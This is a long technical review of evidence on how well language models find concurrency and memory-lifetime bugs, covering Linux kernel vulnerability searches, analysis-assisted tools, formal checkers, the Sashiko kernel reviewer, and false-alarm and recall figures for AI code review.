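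The search used a model that OpenAI had not released, according to *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws* (Kovacs, 2026). Press accounts differ on the model's name. Fikar calls it GPT-5.6 Cyber in *OpenAI našlo 948 lokálních eskalací práv v linuxovém jádře*, while Stegmüller's article is titled *GPT-6 Cyber*.

Fikar adds that the newer model found about five times as many of these vulnerabilities as GPT-5.6 Sol had in July, even though maintainers had been repairing the kernel since then. Sol must therefore have found about 190. If both searches covered the same code and most of the bugs were already there in July, Sol missed at least four-fifths of what the newer model found. A search can find 190 serious vulnerabilities and still have low recall, and nobody knows how many the October search missed.

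### How many were races or lifetime errors?

These totals don't show whether models are good at finding races and lifetime errors, because they don't separate those bugs from the rest. OpenAI groups its 948 bugs by what an attacker gains. A missing length check and a use-after-free can both give an attacker full control, so they can fall in the same group. Antipov's account of the stages doesn't sort the bugs by cause either.

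Models have found individual lifetime bugs in the Linux kernel. In July 2026, Nebula Security announced GhostLock, a use-after-free that its AI platform VEGA had found in the kernel's code for futexes, which programs use to build locks. Whittaker (2026), in *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011*, describes a cleanup function that could leave behind a pointer to an object that no longer existed. Nebula confirmed the bug with a working attack. Later that month, Mascellino (2026), in *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched*, reported another use-after-free, in the code that schedules network traffic.

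Anthropic says its model Claude Mythos Preview took control of Linux systems by exploiting "subtle race conditions". Like the lifetime cases, this is evidence that models can find such bugs, but it doesn't include a count of the races the model missed.

One attempt to sort the flood of reports comes closest to a breakdown. Alsawaf (2026), in *Re: 432 Linux kernel CVEs*, classified all 481 kernel flaws that had received a number in the public CVE catalogue since 1 July 2026. Alsawaf, who works on the kernel for a company that distributes Linux, sorted them by severity and by how many systems they expose, and singled out nine as the most important. Going by the descriptions, five of the nine are lifetime errors:

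| Part of the kernel | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| Driver for an Intel network card | The code frees a rejected packet, then uses it while handling the next one |
| Shared code for network file systems | The code releases a page of memory before the read that fills it has finished |
| Client for the 9p file system | A failed lookup gives up a reference that the caller still owns |
| IPsec, which encrypts network traffic | A failed copy destroys queues that still belong to the original |
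| ksmbd | A cleanup routine frees an expired file handle that other threads are still using |

The ksmbd bug closely resembles the one o3 found. In both, one thread frees an object while other threads can still reach it. In the ksmbd bug, the cleanup routine releases a lock before it frees the handle. The 9p and IPsec bugs violate ownership rules.

But five out of nine isn't an estimate of what models find, because Alsawaf chose the nine for their severity, and use-after-free bugs tend to be severe. His list also doesn't show whether a person, a model or a conventional tool found each bug.

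Alsawaf sorted the flaws with Claude models, which gives some evidence of how reliably they judge bugs. Cheaper models dismissed 418 of the 481 flaws, and Claude Opus 4.8 examined the remaining 63 in detail. It dismissed 36 of those, then tried to refute its findings on the last 27. In these later checks, the system withdrew two serious ratings and corrected the reasoning behind a third. Alsawaf concludes that a single pass by a model "is not reliable on its own". He doesn't report a comparison with human experts, so we can't tell how many mistakes remained.

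Even a complete breakdown of the bugs found by AI would have to be compared with the mix of bugs in the code the models searched. Finding that 30% were races would suggest a weakness if races made up 60% of the bugs in that code, but a strength if they made up 10%. Nobody knows the proportions among bugs that are still undiscovered. Testing models on a set of known bugs, sorted by cause and hidden from the model, would avoid this problem.

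OpenAI's method of confirming bugs probably also favours some kinds over others. Tools that detect memory errors can catch a use-after-free when a program touches memory it has released, but they wouldn't detect a race that only loses an update, like the one in OrderFeed. A race that needs unusual timing may also fail to appear in 30 hours of testing. Few of the Linux concurrency bugs that Gong and colleagues studied came with a way to reproduce them, so a search that counts only reproduced bugs is likely to miss many real races.

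## Do program-analysis tools and formal checkers make up for the weakness?

Running a program is a poor way to catch a race that needs unusual timing. Without running the program, a static analyser can list every access to a shared variable, and a formal checker can work through every interleaving of a small system. Neither can determine what the programmer meant, but a language model might help with that. Researchers have combined models with these tools in three ways. Some use conventional analysis to select facts for a model to judge. Others use a model to filter an analyser's warnings. A third group has a model propose a design or a bug, then uses a formal checker to decide whether the design is correct or the bug is real.

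### Selecting the facts for a model

*Automated detection of atomicity violations in large-scale systems* (He, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes Clover, a tool for C programs that run on small devices and respond to interrupts. In the paper's example, the main program adds one to a clock's seconds, and an interrupt handler sets the seconds to 1. If the interrupt arrives between the main program's load and its store, the store overwrites the handler's value. This is the same lost update as in OrderFeed, except that an interrupt handler takes the place of the second thread.

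Clover looks for three accesses to one variable: two in a row by the interrupted code, with one by the handler in between. Each access is a read or a write, which gives eight combinations. Clover treats four of them as faults:

| Interrupted code | Handler | Interrupted code | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Write | Read | Two reads that should agree give different values |
| Read | Write | Write | The handler's value is lost |
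| Write | Write | Read | The code reads back a value it didn't write |
| Write | Read | Write | The handler sees an unfinished value |

The tool works in four steps:

1. A static analysis finds the global variables that the main program and the handlers share. It records each read and write and drops any variable that can't match one of the four patterns.
2. For each remaining variable, it extracts the functions that use it and all their callers.
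3. It adds a comment at each access that gives the line number and says whether the access is a read or a write. A model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then searches this shortened program for one pattern at a time.
4. A second prompt asks the model whether the program can really reach the fault. In one case, the model withdrew two of three reports because they depended on a branch whose condition was never true.

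He and colleagues tested Clover on 141 programs with 381 known faults. It found 86.6% of them, and 92.3% of its reports were right. When the researchers removed the static analysis, both figures fell to about 43%. The loss was greatest on the programs taken from real devices. These are the percentages of faults found:

| Programs | Average lines | Clover | Without the static analysis | Better of two conventional analysers |
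|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written test cases | 57 | 93 | 57 | 89 |
| Adapted competition programs | 29 | 92 | 67 | 87 |
| Programs from real devices | 565 | 79 | 13 | 42 |

On short programs, a conventional analyser did almost as well as the model combined with static analysis. On longer ones, the combination found nearly twice as many faults as the better analyser and six times as many as the model alone, which found 13%. The model alone probably wasn't missing code it needed, since the static analysis shortens what the model reads. This supports the claim that models rely on nearby code, at least for a model from 2024. However, a report counted as correct only if it gave the right line numbers. The static analysis had supplied these as comments, so the model alone may have lost some of its score by miscounting lines.

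Clover still relies on the model to identify the object each access refers to. The static analysis treats a structure such as the clock as a single variable, so the model has to distinguish the clock's seconds field from its other fields. Clover also uses the four patterns as a proxy for the programmer's intention. If a handler reads a progress counter between two updates, the accesses match the last pattern, but the programmer may have intended that read.

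### Bringing distant accesses together

*ConFL* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the work in the same way for large Java projects, but it starts from a bug report and has to find the faulty method. One report, about the database Apache Druid, includes log messages from the class WorkerTaskMonitor, but the race is in another class, RemoteTaskRunner. FlexFL, an earlier tool that relied on a model, used the class name in the report as a surface cue, so it looked up WorkerTaskMonitor and never reached RemoteTaskRunner.

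Before using a model, ConFL searches the source code for thread entry points, the methods where threads begin their work. For each entry point, it lists the shared variables that the thread may reach through any number of calls, and the locks around each access. When two entry points may reach the same variable, it records an interaction. Suppose a monitoring thread calls handled() in OrderFeed while the pool runs handle(). The record would list the two threads and the counter, and show that neither thread takes a lock. This gives a model the facts about a non-local rule in one place.

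The model then narrows the search from project components to packages to entry points, and finally ranks the suspicious methods. In tests on eight Java projects, ConFL ranked a faulty method first for 132 bugs and in the top five for 216. Each bug scores 1 if the right method is ranked first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third and so on, and the average over all bugs is the mean reciprocal rank. ConFL's was 0.503, more than 60% above the best rival's. These figures imply a test set of about 310 to 390 bugs, so the first suggestion was right for about 34% to 43% of them.

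ConFL's analysis doesn't work out happens-before chains, so its records don't show whether two accesses can happen at the same time. The model has to determine that itself. The model is also given a bug report to guide it, which a reviewer of new code doesn't have.

### Following an object's state

For memory faults, Cheng and colleagues use typestate to choose which facts to give the model. Their system, LTFix, needs an input that makes the program fail. It first runs the program on that input with a memory-error detector to find where the failure occurs and what kind it is. It then reruns the program in a debugger, stopping only where the object's state changes, for example from live to released. At each stop, it records the line, the state change and the chain of calls that led there. The model receives this record, along with the path from the allocation to the error, and writes a repair.

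LTFix correctly repaired 37 of 49 real memory errors in 14 projects. SWE-agent, a general coding agent, repaired about 19 and used 41 times as many tokens. The researchers also gave models the function where an error appeared, its full chain of callers and a precise explanation of the cause. No model correctly repaired the use-after-free that runs through six functions, so missing context can't explain that failure. Writing a repair is harder than recognising a fault, though, so this is weaker evidence about how well models review code.

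Tools that need a failing input work well for lifecycle faults that occur on every run with that input, but poorly for races, because the same input may cause a failure only once in thousands of runs.

### Filtering an analyser's warnings

Static analysers often report far more faults than exist. Suture, an analyser for the Linux kernel, traces user-supplied numbers to places where they could do harm, such as an array index. It raised 251 warnings about device drivers in an Android kernel, and only 24 were real bugs. Li and colleagues built BugLens to filter such warnings with a model.

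BugLens first tells the model to assume that an attacker can set the flagged number to any value and that no safety check will stop the attack. If the code would still be harmless, BugLens drops the warning. In a test on 120 warnings with the model o3-mini, this step removed 60 of the 98 false warnings and none of the 22 real ones. Ignoring the checks at this stage keeps the model from judging code safe because of a check that doesn't work.

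The next stage examines the checks. In the paper's example, the program carries out a risky operation on x only if x is at most 100 and a setting called other_config isn't SKIP. Before that, it calls a function named check_x. The model has to list every path through this function, when the program takes it and what it guarantees:

| When the program takes the path | What the path guarantees |
|---|---|
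| other_config is SKIP | Nothing |
| config is 1 | x is between 0 and 100 |
| config is 2 | x is above 0 |
| config has any other value | Nothing |

The SKIP path doesn't matter, because it never reaches the risky operation. But the last path does, so x can still be negative at that operation despite the name check_x. The model can request the source of any function it needs, and BugLens takes a majority vote over several answers.

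With o3-mini, BugLens kept all 24 real bugs and reduced the false warnings from 227 to 9. The share of correct warnings rose from 10% to 72%, for about ten cents per warning. Human reviewers had earlier dismissed four of the 24 bugs as false alarms.

The procedure helped some models much more than others. These are the results on the 120 warnings, first with a plain question about whether the warning was a real bug and then with the full procedure:

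| | Plain question: real bugs missed (of 22) | Plain question: false alarms kept (of 98) | BugLens: real bugs missed | BugLens: false alarms kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 |
| o1 | 18 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | 23 | 1 | 9 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5 | 42 | 4 | 7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 24 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 | 51 | 13 | 2 |

The first four models became better at telling real bugs from false alarms. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet mainly became more reluctant to report anything. For both, the average of the share of real bugs kept and the share of false alarms removed was slightly lower with BugLens than with the plain question. The result for o3-mini may be inflated, because Li and colleagues chose it as their main model after it scored best in this comparison.

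"All 24" means all the real bugs among Suture's warnings, because a filter can't recover bugs that the analyser never reported. BugLens also relies on Suture's tracing of where a number goes, and errors in that tracing caused five of the remaining false alarms.

Li and colleagues warn, with good reason, that their results may not carry over to data races. A model can decide whether x is in range by following its value along a path through the code. But to decide whether a race warning matters, it has to know which threads can reach two places in the code at the same time, and that often depends on an unwritten contract with the callers, as it does for OrderFeed's connection.

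### A two-lock deadlock in a Petri net

In *CIR+CVN*, Zhang and Liu (2026) have a model describe the threads and a checker examine their interleavings. The model reads a written specification of the system, states which lock protects which variable, and lists the steps of each thread. The description language allows only one name for each shared object, so the model has to determine which names refer to the same lock before the checker starts.

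Suppose someone adds two locks to OrderFeed, one for the counter and one for the connection. The method handle() updates the counter and then records the shipment in the database. A new method, report(), uses the connection first and then the counter. In simplified form, the description would be:

```
handle:  lock(counter)     lock(connection)  unlock(connection)  unlock(counter)
report:  lock(connection)  lock(counter)     unlock(counter)     unlock(connection)
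```

A translator turns this into a Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places. Each thread has a token that marks its next step, and each lock has a token that is present when the lock is free. A thread can run lock(counter) only if it has reached that step and the token for counter is present. Running lock(counter) removes that token and moves the thread's token forward. Running unlock(counter) puts the token for counter back.

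| Event | Free locks | Thread running handle() | Thread running report() |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both | Next: lock counter | Next: lock connection |
| handle() locks the counter | Connection | Next: lock connection | Next: lock connection |
| report() locks the connection | None | Waits for connection | Waits for counter |

In the last row, no token can move and neither thread has finished, so the checker reports a deadlock. These eight steps could interleave in 70 ways if locks never blocked, but the net has only 19 reachable states. The checker visits all 19 and finds one deadlock. A test would miss this deadlock whenever one thread took both locks before the other took any.

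The checker sends the model the steps that led to the deadlock, and the model edits the description. The usual repair here is to make both methods lock the counter first. Deleting the locks from report() would also end the deadlock. The checker's fixed rules can catch that mistake only if the description includes report()'s use of the counter and states which lock protects it.

The description also contains goals, such as "both threads finish", which the system uses to reject repairs that remove a bug by removing behaviour the program needs. In tests with five models, this check rejected two of 24 repairs that had passed every other test. In one of them, Qwen 3.5 had moved the signal that wakes a waiting thread into a branch that the program couldn't always reach. Both models corrected their repairs after one more attempt.

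Given accurate descriptions of nine small systems, the checker found all five definite bugs and raised no alarm on the three correct systems. It also gave a warning about the ninth, where two threads could block each other while a third kept running. GPT-5, Claude 4.6 Opus, Gemini 3 Pro and Qwen 3.5 repaired all five bugs, and DeepSeek-V3 repaired four. No system had more than three threads or 218 states. Zhang and Liu didn't test whether the models could find or repair the same bugs without the checker, so we don't know how much the checker helped.

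To test whether models describe a system faithfully, each model was given six systems to describe, all with a fault in their specifications. Three descriptions left the fault out, one by Qwen 3.5 and two by DeepSeek-V3. Each time, the model wrote a consistent lock order where the specification called for a conflicting one, so the checker correctly passed the description.

Zhang and Liu consider these cases harmless because their system designs new programs, and the new design is correct. In a review of existing code, such an omission would be dangerous because a description that leaves out the fault would pass the checker, but the real program would still deadlock. Even for new programs, the model writes the description and the code separately, and nothing proves that they match.

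### Proving that a bug exists

Mizzle, the system in which Claude Opus 5.5 proved 34 data races, avoids this gap by using a translator instead of the model to convert the OCaml program into the language of the proofs. Moine and colleagues also have an easier claim to check, because a proof that a program can fail has to follow only one interleaving, while the Petri-net checker has to visit every reachable state to show that a program can't deadlock.

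The same method covers faults that aren't data races. A shared data structure is linearizable if overlapping calls always give results that the same calls could have given if run one at a time. In the faulty stack that loses an item, one thread adds 1 while another adds 2. After both calls finish, a third call removes 2 and a fourth finds the stack empty. Running these calls one at a time couldn't give these results in any order, because two items went in and only one came out.

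Moine and colleagues planted 23 bugs of this kind in stacks, queues, lists and hash tables. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 23 in each of three runs, at an average cost of 71 cents per proof. The agent that searched the published Saturn library proved that a queue with limited capacity has the same kind of bug. The queue relies on a pointer to its last item, so it can report that it has room when it is full if an unfinished insertion hasn't yet updated that pointer.

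If the checker accepts a proof that a bug exists, the bug is real, provided that the translator, the formal model of OCaml and any assumptions about library functions are correct. A failed attempt doesn't show whether there is a bug, because the code model may have missed it.

The researchers also supplied a formal statement of how each data structure should behave, which ordinary application code rarely has. Without such a statement, a model could still use Mizzle to prove that an OCaml version of OrderFeed's counter has a race. But it could prove that a program wrongly loses an update between two properly locked steps only if someone had first stated that no update may be lost. Mizzle also can't express a use-after-free, because OCaml programmers don't release memory by hand, so it doesn't cover the lifecycle faults that cause so much trouble in the Linux kernel.

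### Proofs for 123 libraries

Proving that a program is free of some fault can take experts years. Verifying the operating-system kernel seL4, for example, took 20 person-years. Even then, a proof establishes only the stated property under the stated conditions.

Suppose someone proved that the kernel's file server never misuses memory when it runs on a single thread. That proof would rule out the Kerberos bug that Heelan described, but not the logoff bug, which needs a second thread. To extend the proof to several threads, they would have to specify which calls may overlap and which locks the callers hold, and programmers often leave those contracts unwritten.

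### Can agents write the analysers themselves?

Once someone has written a contract as a rule, a static analyser can check it on every later change, quickly and without a model. *CheckerBench* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether coding agents can write such rules. In each of its 300 tasks, the agent receives the code before and after the fix for a real vulnerability, along with a static analyser and its documentation. It has 50 minutes to write a checker that reports the vulnerability in the original code but not in the fixed code.

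Across 21 combinations of model and agent software, an average of 32% of attempts passed. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.8 in the OpenCode agent, passed 45%. A larger share of attempts, 74%, produced a checker that compiled and distinguished the vulnerable version from the fixed one. To pass, the agent also had to finish in time, the checker had to avoid too many false alarms on the project's current code, and another model had to approve the rule and the agent's working method. When He and colleagues dropped the requirements about working method and normal completion for one combination, its pass rate rose from 40% to 49%.

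The agents depended heavily on conventional tools and written guidance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed 40% of the tasks with everything available. It passed 13% when the researchers hid the results of compiling and running its checker, and 8% when they removed a library of instructions and examples. With a single attempt and no tools, it solved one task in 300. Conditions differed somewhat between runs, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but those differences can't easily explain gaps this large.

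Agents sometimes repeat the weakness that checkers are supposed to remedy when they write the checkers themselves. In some failures, they planned an analysis that would follow the different paths through a program, but wrote one that only matched the shape of the code and left out the conditions about locks. Such a checker would judge code by its surface features every time it ran. The benchmark doesn't show how common this is for concurrency faults, because its three most frequent kinds of fault are writing outside a buffer, reading outside a buffer and opening files outside a permitted directory.

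## What does the evidence mean for using models as code reviewers?

A static analyser can search a whole project every time it runs. A code reviewer usually starts from a diff, which shows the lines that a change adds or removes and a few unchanged lines around them. Suppose two programmers change the OrderFeed program in the same week. One edits the calling code:

```diff
     pool.submit(() -> feed.handle(order));
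 }
-pool.close();
+pool.shutdown();
 feed.stop();
```

The other edits handle():

```diff
         if (order.status() == "PAID") {
             order.ship();
+            Shipments.record(connection, order);
         }
```

Either edit is harmless alone, but together they let a task use a closed connection. Each diff shows only half of the fault, so a reviewer has to suspect that another file matters and then open it.

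Many tests of AI reviewers did not let the model see code elsewhere in the project. *From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists eight earlier benchmarks for code review. Four supply only a single method or a fragment of a diff, two add related source code, and two supply the whole project. A low score on one of the first four is therefore weak evidence that models rely on nearby code.

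### Sashiko

Linux developers call a proposed change a patch and send it to a mailing list for review. In March 2026, Gushchin (2026), in *Introduce Sashiko (agentic review of Linux kernel changes)*, announced a system that reviews every patch sent to the main Linux list. It uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and can read the surrounding code as well as the patch. The Linux Foundation's *Sashiko* page describes eleven stages:

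| Stage | Task |
|---|---|
| 1 | Judge the purpose and overall design of the patch |
| 2 | Check that the code does what its description claims |
| 3 | Trace execution for logic errors and unhandled failures |
| 4 | Check object lifetimes: leaks, use-after-free, double frees |
| 5 | Check locking: races, deadlocks, thread safety |
| 6 | Look for security faults, such as buffer overflows |
| 7 | Check code that controls hardware |
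| 8 | Merge duplicate concerns |
| 9 | Compare the remaining concerns with those the model dismissed, and settle conflicts by checking the code |
| 10 | Filter out false positives and estimate severity |
| 11 | Write the review as an email |

Stages 4 and 5 direct the model to lifecycle and concurrency faults even when nothing in the patch suggests them. Stage 9 deals with conflicting judgements, which matters because models sometimes identify a race and then dismiss it. As described, though, this stage can only discard concerns, not restore those the model wrongly dismissed.

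Sashiko's developers measured its recall using the latest 1,000 kernel commits with a "Fixes:" line, which names the earlier change that introduced the bug. Sashiko found 53.6% of the bugs. The Linux Foundation calls this "in some sense" better than human level, because all of them had passed human review.

That comparison is unfair to human reviewers because the developers' sample contains only bugs that human reviewers missed. If a reviewer catches a bug in a patch, the bug never enters the kernel and never needs a "Fixes:" commit. Suppose human reviewers stop 70 of every 100 faulty patches. Only the other 30 can enter the sample, so the humans must score zero out of 30, while Sashiko finds about 16. We don't know how many of the first 70 Sashiko would have caught. It would score zero on a sample made up only of bugs that it had missed and people had caught.

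The 53.6% is still a useful estimate of what Sashiko could add to human review. It suggests that the system could catch about half of the bugs that reviewers miss and somebody later finds. It doesn't cover bugs that nobody has found yet. Because it is a single figure for all kinds of bug, we also can't tell whether stages 4 and 5 work as well as the others.

The closest thing to a breakdown is *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* (2026), by a Microsoft employee who works on Linux. A program sorted 466 of Sashiko's comments by their wording. It found that 72% were about the patch itself, 12% were about how the patch interacts with existing code, and 9% were about older bugs nearby. It couldn't classify the rest. The comments on interactions mention things like callers, lock state and concurrent access, so Sashiko does look beyond the changed lines. But the program would probably count a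 comment about a missing lock in new code as one about the patch, and it didn't check whether any comment was right.

### How many of Sashiko's comments are wrong?

The Linux Foundation estimates from limited manual checks that the false positive rate is "well within 20% range", and describes most of the false positives as a grey area. Kernel maintainers disagree about whether that is good enough. *The role of LLMs in patch review* reports that in March 2026 Andrew Morton, who maintains the kernel's memory-management code, proposed requiring patch authors to respond to Sashiko's comments. Lorenzo Stoakes and other maintainers objected.

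Morton cited a hit rate of about 60% on real bugs. *What's Actually in a Sashiko Review?* reports Stoakes's reply that the figure was per review, not per comment. If a review has two comments and each has a 37% chance of being right, the chance that at least one is right is 60%. The reviews in that analysis averaged a little over two comments. Even the 60% figure is hard to reconcile with a false-positive rate below 20%, so the two sides may classify doubtful comments differently.

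Correct comments can also be a burden. About one review in five described bugs that the patch's author hadn't written, and descriptions of those bugs made up 28% of the text in such reviews on average. A programmer who changes one line may therefore receive a report of an old race nearby and feel obliged to deal with it. The report may be correct and valuable to Linux, but dealing with it takes the programmer time.

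When Gushchin announced Sashiko, Stoakes said he would fix the bugs it had reported in his own patches and expected it to get much better. In another exchange, *Stop false review statements*, one developer complained of "useless noise". Another replied that Sashiko had found many real bugs in patches that people had already approved, and that they trusted its feedback "significantly more than human reviews". In July 2026, after a dispute over Sashiko, Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux, called AI "clearly a useful" tool, according to Ferreira (2026), *Linus Torvalds rebukes anti-AI stances in the Linux kernel code review process*.

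### When models reject correct code

False alarms can depend on how the question is worded. Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty solution. The models had to say whether the code met its description. One prompt asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the third asked for an explanation and a corrected program if the answer was no. These are the percentages for the 164 tasks from the benchmark HumanEval:

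| | Correct code rejected: verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix | Faulty code accepted: verdict only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26 | 59 | 73 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26 | 34 | 36 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 26 | 23 | 34 | 9 | 5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 36 | 31 | 49 | 7 | 5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57 | 87 | 84 | 17 | 6 |

For GPT-4o, the longest prompt prevented four wrong approvals but caused 77 more wrong rejections. The model's balanced accuracy, which averages the share of correct code it passed and the share of faulty code it caught, fell from 86% to 63%.

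Jin and Chen say that this contradicts the belief that explanations improve reasoning. I think that goes too far, because the prompts ask for the verdict before the explanation, so writing the explanation couldn't help the model reach its verdict. A better reading is that asking a model for a fix makes it more likely to find something to fix.

In nearly half of the 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code, the model claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14%, it invented a requirement. Complaints about style or speed were rare. Jin and Chen propose running both the original program and the model's fix against tests, so that a plausible explanation isn't enough to reject a program. That should work well for programs like these, which have no threads, but it would work badly for race conditions, because a program with a race can still pass the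 tests.

These results look much worse than those of Bayer and colleagues, who found that 14 models raised few false alarms on complete C programs. Both the models and the questions differ. Bayer and colleagues defined each violation exactly, while a description in ordinary language leaves room for a model to add requirements.

### Reviews that last several rounds

Real reviews often take several rounds, in which a reviewer comments, the author changes the code, and the reviewer decides whether the change solves the problem. Zheng and colleagues built MCR-Bench from 2,269 such reviews on GitHub, which average 3.8 rounds. In each round, the model receives the current diff, the linked issues and the discussion so far, and has to list the defects and label each as new, open, resolved or reopened.

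Claude Haiku 4.5 had the best F1 score, at 55%. It found 63% of the defects, and 58% of its reports were right. GPT-5.2 scored 54%. Scores generally fell as reviews went on, and Claude Haiku 4.5's fell from 65% in the second round to 48% in the seventh.

The results by type of defect bear on the rule-gap claim, that models fail more on non-local rules. These are the percentages of defects found:

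| | Average of seven models | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Missing checks | 56 | 65 |
| Resources and state | 50 | 64 |
| Logic | 50 | 65 |
| Interfaces between components | 45 | 58 |
| Organisation of the code | 39 | 57 |

Resource faults, the category closest to lifecycle rules, were among the easier faults for models to notice. Interface faults, where implicit contracts matter most, were somewhat harder than logic faults, but badly organised code was harder still. The benchmark has no separate category for threading faults.

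Four programmers also classified the causes of the errors. They attributed 23% of the missed defects to dependencies across files or effects elsewhere in the program, and 22% to shallow pattern matching. These two causes roughly match the claims that models rely on nearby code and surface cues, and together they account for less than half of the misses. Another 25% were defects that the model stopped tracking between rounds, and 15% were partly fixed defects that it treated as fully fixed. The most common kind of false alarm was a report of a defect that the author had already fixed.

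MCR-Bench has the opposite bias to Sashiko's sample. It contains only defects that human reviewers raised, and the researchers removed changes that later turned out to have introduced bugs. If a model found a real race that every reviewer had missed, the benchmark would count it as a false positive. But the discussion given to the model already mentioned some of the defects, which made those easier to find. So neither 54% nor 63% measures a model's recall on all the faults in a set of changes.

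### Rules that need judgement

A team can ask a model to check one rule at a time instead of asking it to find any defect. Naik and colleagues tested this on 536 files covering 15 recommended Python practices, such as using a secure random generator for passwords. About half of the files violated the practice being checked, and the prompt stated that practice and gave examples. GPT-5 was right in 91% of its reports but found only 57% of the violations. GPT-4o was right in 89% of its reports and found 68% of the violations.

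The researchers also trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 53,000 examples that a conventional tool had labelled for easier rules. On the harder practices, its recall rose from 17% to 70%, and the share of its reports that were correct rose from 53% to 70%. Since both rose, the model wasn't just flagging more code. It was still poor at identifying the lines that broke the rule.

A team can also let a static analyser raise warnings and ask a model which ones to ignore. In *Beyond Benchmarks* (November 2026), Deshapriya, Licorish and colleagues tested three models on four sets of Java warnings they had labelled by hand. The best F1 score ranged from 52% to 96%, depending on the set. In one set, 85% of the warnings were real, so a program that never dismissed a warning would have been right 85% of the time. The three models were right between 83% and 91% of the time.

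The models' accuracy depended heavily on the rule. They were right on 87% to 90% of the warnings about missing comments, which concern a single line, and on 51% to 64% of those about the Law of Demeter. Roughly, this rule allows a method to call methods only on objects it holds, receives or creates. Checking it requires connecting scattered lines.

The two difficult rules both need judgement, which may explain the results better than the difference between local and non-local rules does. The models received the scattered lines for the non-local rule, and they did hardly any better on "magic numbers", where they scored between 54% and 67%. Magic numbers are unexplained constants, which a reader can usually see within one line. Only three of the warnings in the printed results concern threads or unclosed resources. All three models got them right, but three warnings are too few to estimate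 a rate.

Deshapriya and colleagues also had several copies of a model argue for and against each warning before another copy decided. The debate cost about four times as much and brought no significant improvement. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the Law of Demeter fell from 64% to 33%.

### What a flag and a silence are worth

The share of reports that are right depends on how common faults are, and in most of these tests they were far more common than in everyday work. Here is an invented example. A team makes 1,000 changes, and 20 of them contain a concurrency fault. A model flags half of the faulty changes and 5% of the sound ones:

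| | Flagged | Passed in silence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Sound | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 59 | 941 | 1,000 |

Only 10 of the 59 flags are right. A programmer who accepted every flag would try to fix 49 sound changes and might break some of them. But the flags are still worth reading, because about 17% of the flagged changes are faulty, compared with 2% of all changes.

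A review that flags nothing is less reassuring than it seems. Of the 941 changes that the model passed, 931 (99%) are sound, but 98% of all the changes were sound to begin with. Passing the review therefore lowers the chance that a change is faulty only from one in 50 to one in 94. The model passed ten faulty changes, half of the total, and a team that doesn't check further will ship them.

Different improvements help with different problems:

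| | Flags that are right | Faulty changes passed in silence |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 10 of 59 (17%) | 10 of 941 |
| False alarms on 1% of sound changes | 10 of 20 (50%) | 10 of 980 |
| Recall of 90% | 18 of 67 (27%) | 2 of 933 |

Cutting false alarms makes flags more believable but does nothing for the faults that the model misses. Only better recall makes silence safer.

The invented rates are close to real ones. GPT-5's results on the Python practices imply that it flagged about 6% of the files that followed the rule. Half of the files broke the rule, and 91% of its reports were correct. If only 2% of the files had broken the rule and the model's error rates had stayed the same, about one in six of its reports would have been correct.

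Some products keep false alarms low at the expense of recall. Foma (2026), an AI agent that publishes short notes, reported results from GitHub's ReviewBench leaderboard as of October 2026. The leading entry, a version of GitHub's Copilot, was right in 88% of its reports but found only 26% of the confirmed issues. Its comments are therefore worth taking seriously, but a lack of comments is almost no evidence that the code is free of issues.

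### What to give a model

The best-tested advice is to state the rule. In Wu and colleagues' kernel tests, a one-sentence rule about a function made models far more accurate. For OrderFeed, the prompt might say:

- Several threads may call handle() at once.
- Only the main thread may call start(), load() and stop().
- Every successful start() needs a stop(), after the last task has finished.

With these three sentences, a reviewer of either diff at the start of this section would know what to check. Gushchin similarly advises, from experience with Sashiko, that a short list of concepts that are hard to grasp from the code helps to find bugs and avoid false positives, while long documentation may do harm. He doesn't give measurements.

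It also seems sensible to give the model the callers of a changed method and the code that cleans up after it. The evidence for this is indirect. Overlooked dependencies across files account for nearly a quarter of the misses on MCR-Bench, but Zheng and colleagues didn't repeat those reviews with the relevant files added. Extra files can also distract a model, so the callers are a better choice than everything in the same directory.

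Teams can adjust how strict a model reviewer is. Jin and Chen found that asking a model for a fix usually makes it reject more code, both correct and faulty. The extra rejections of correct code may be acceptable for changes that handle locks, but not for every change. o3's runs on the ksmbd code suggest that repeating a review also raises recall, but each run adds false alarms.

### When to require more than a model's opinion

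A conventional tool should check simple local rules, such as comparing strings with equals(), because it takes little compute and gives the same answer every time. A model is more useful for local rules that need judgement and for suggesting where a non-local rule might be broken. If the model raises no objection to a change to threads or object lifetimes, that shouldn't count as approval. This follows from the arithmetic above, although I know of no trial that compared teams with and without such a policy.

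Which further evidence to ask for depends on the suspected fault:

| Situation | What to require | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|---|
| An error may skip the release of a resource | A test that forces the error and counts what stays open | Not as a filter for models' reports |
| A class promises to be thread-safe | A static check of that promise on every change | Yes, on 1,000 Java projects |
| A model reports a race | An order of steps that a proof checker accepts | Yes, on small OCaml programs and one library |
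| A few threads take several locks | A formal check of every interleaving | Yes, on nine small systems |
| The contract isn't written down | A decision by someone who knows the code, recorded as a rule | No |

A passing test can't rule out a race, so someone who knows the code should review any race report that describes a plausible order of events.

### When a model also wrote the code

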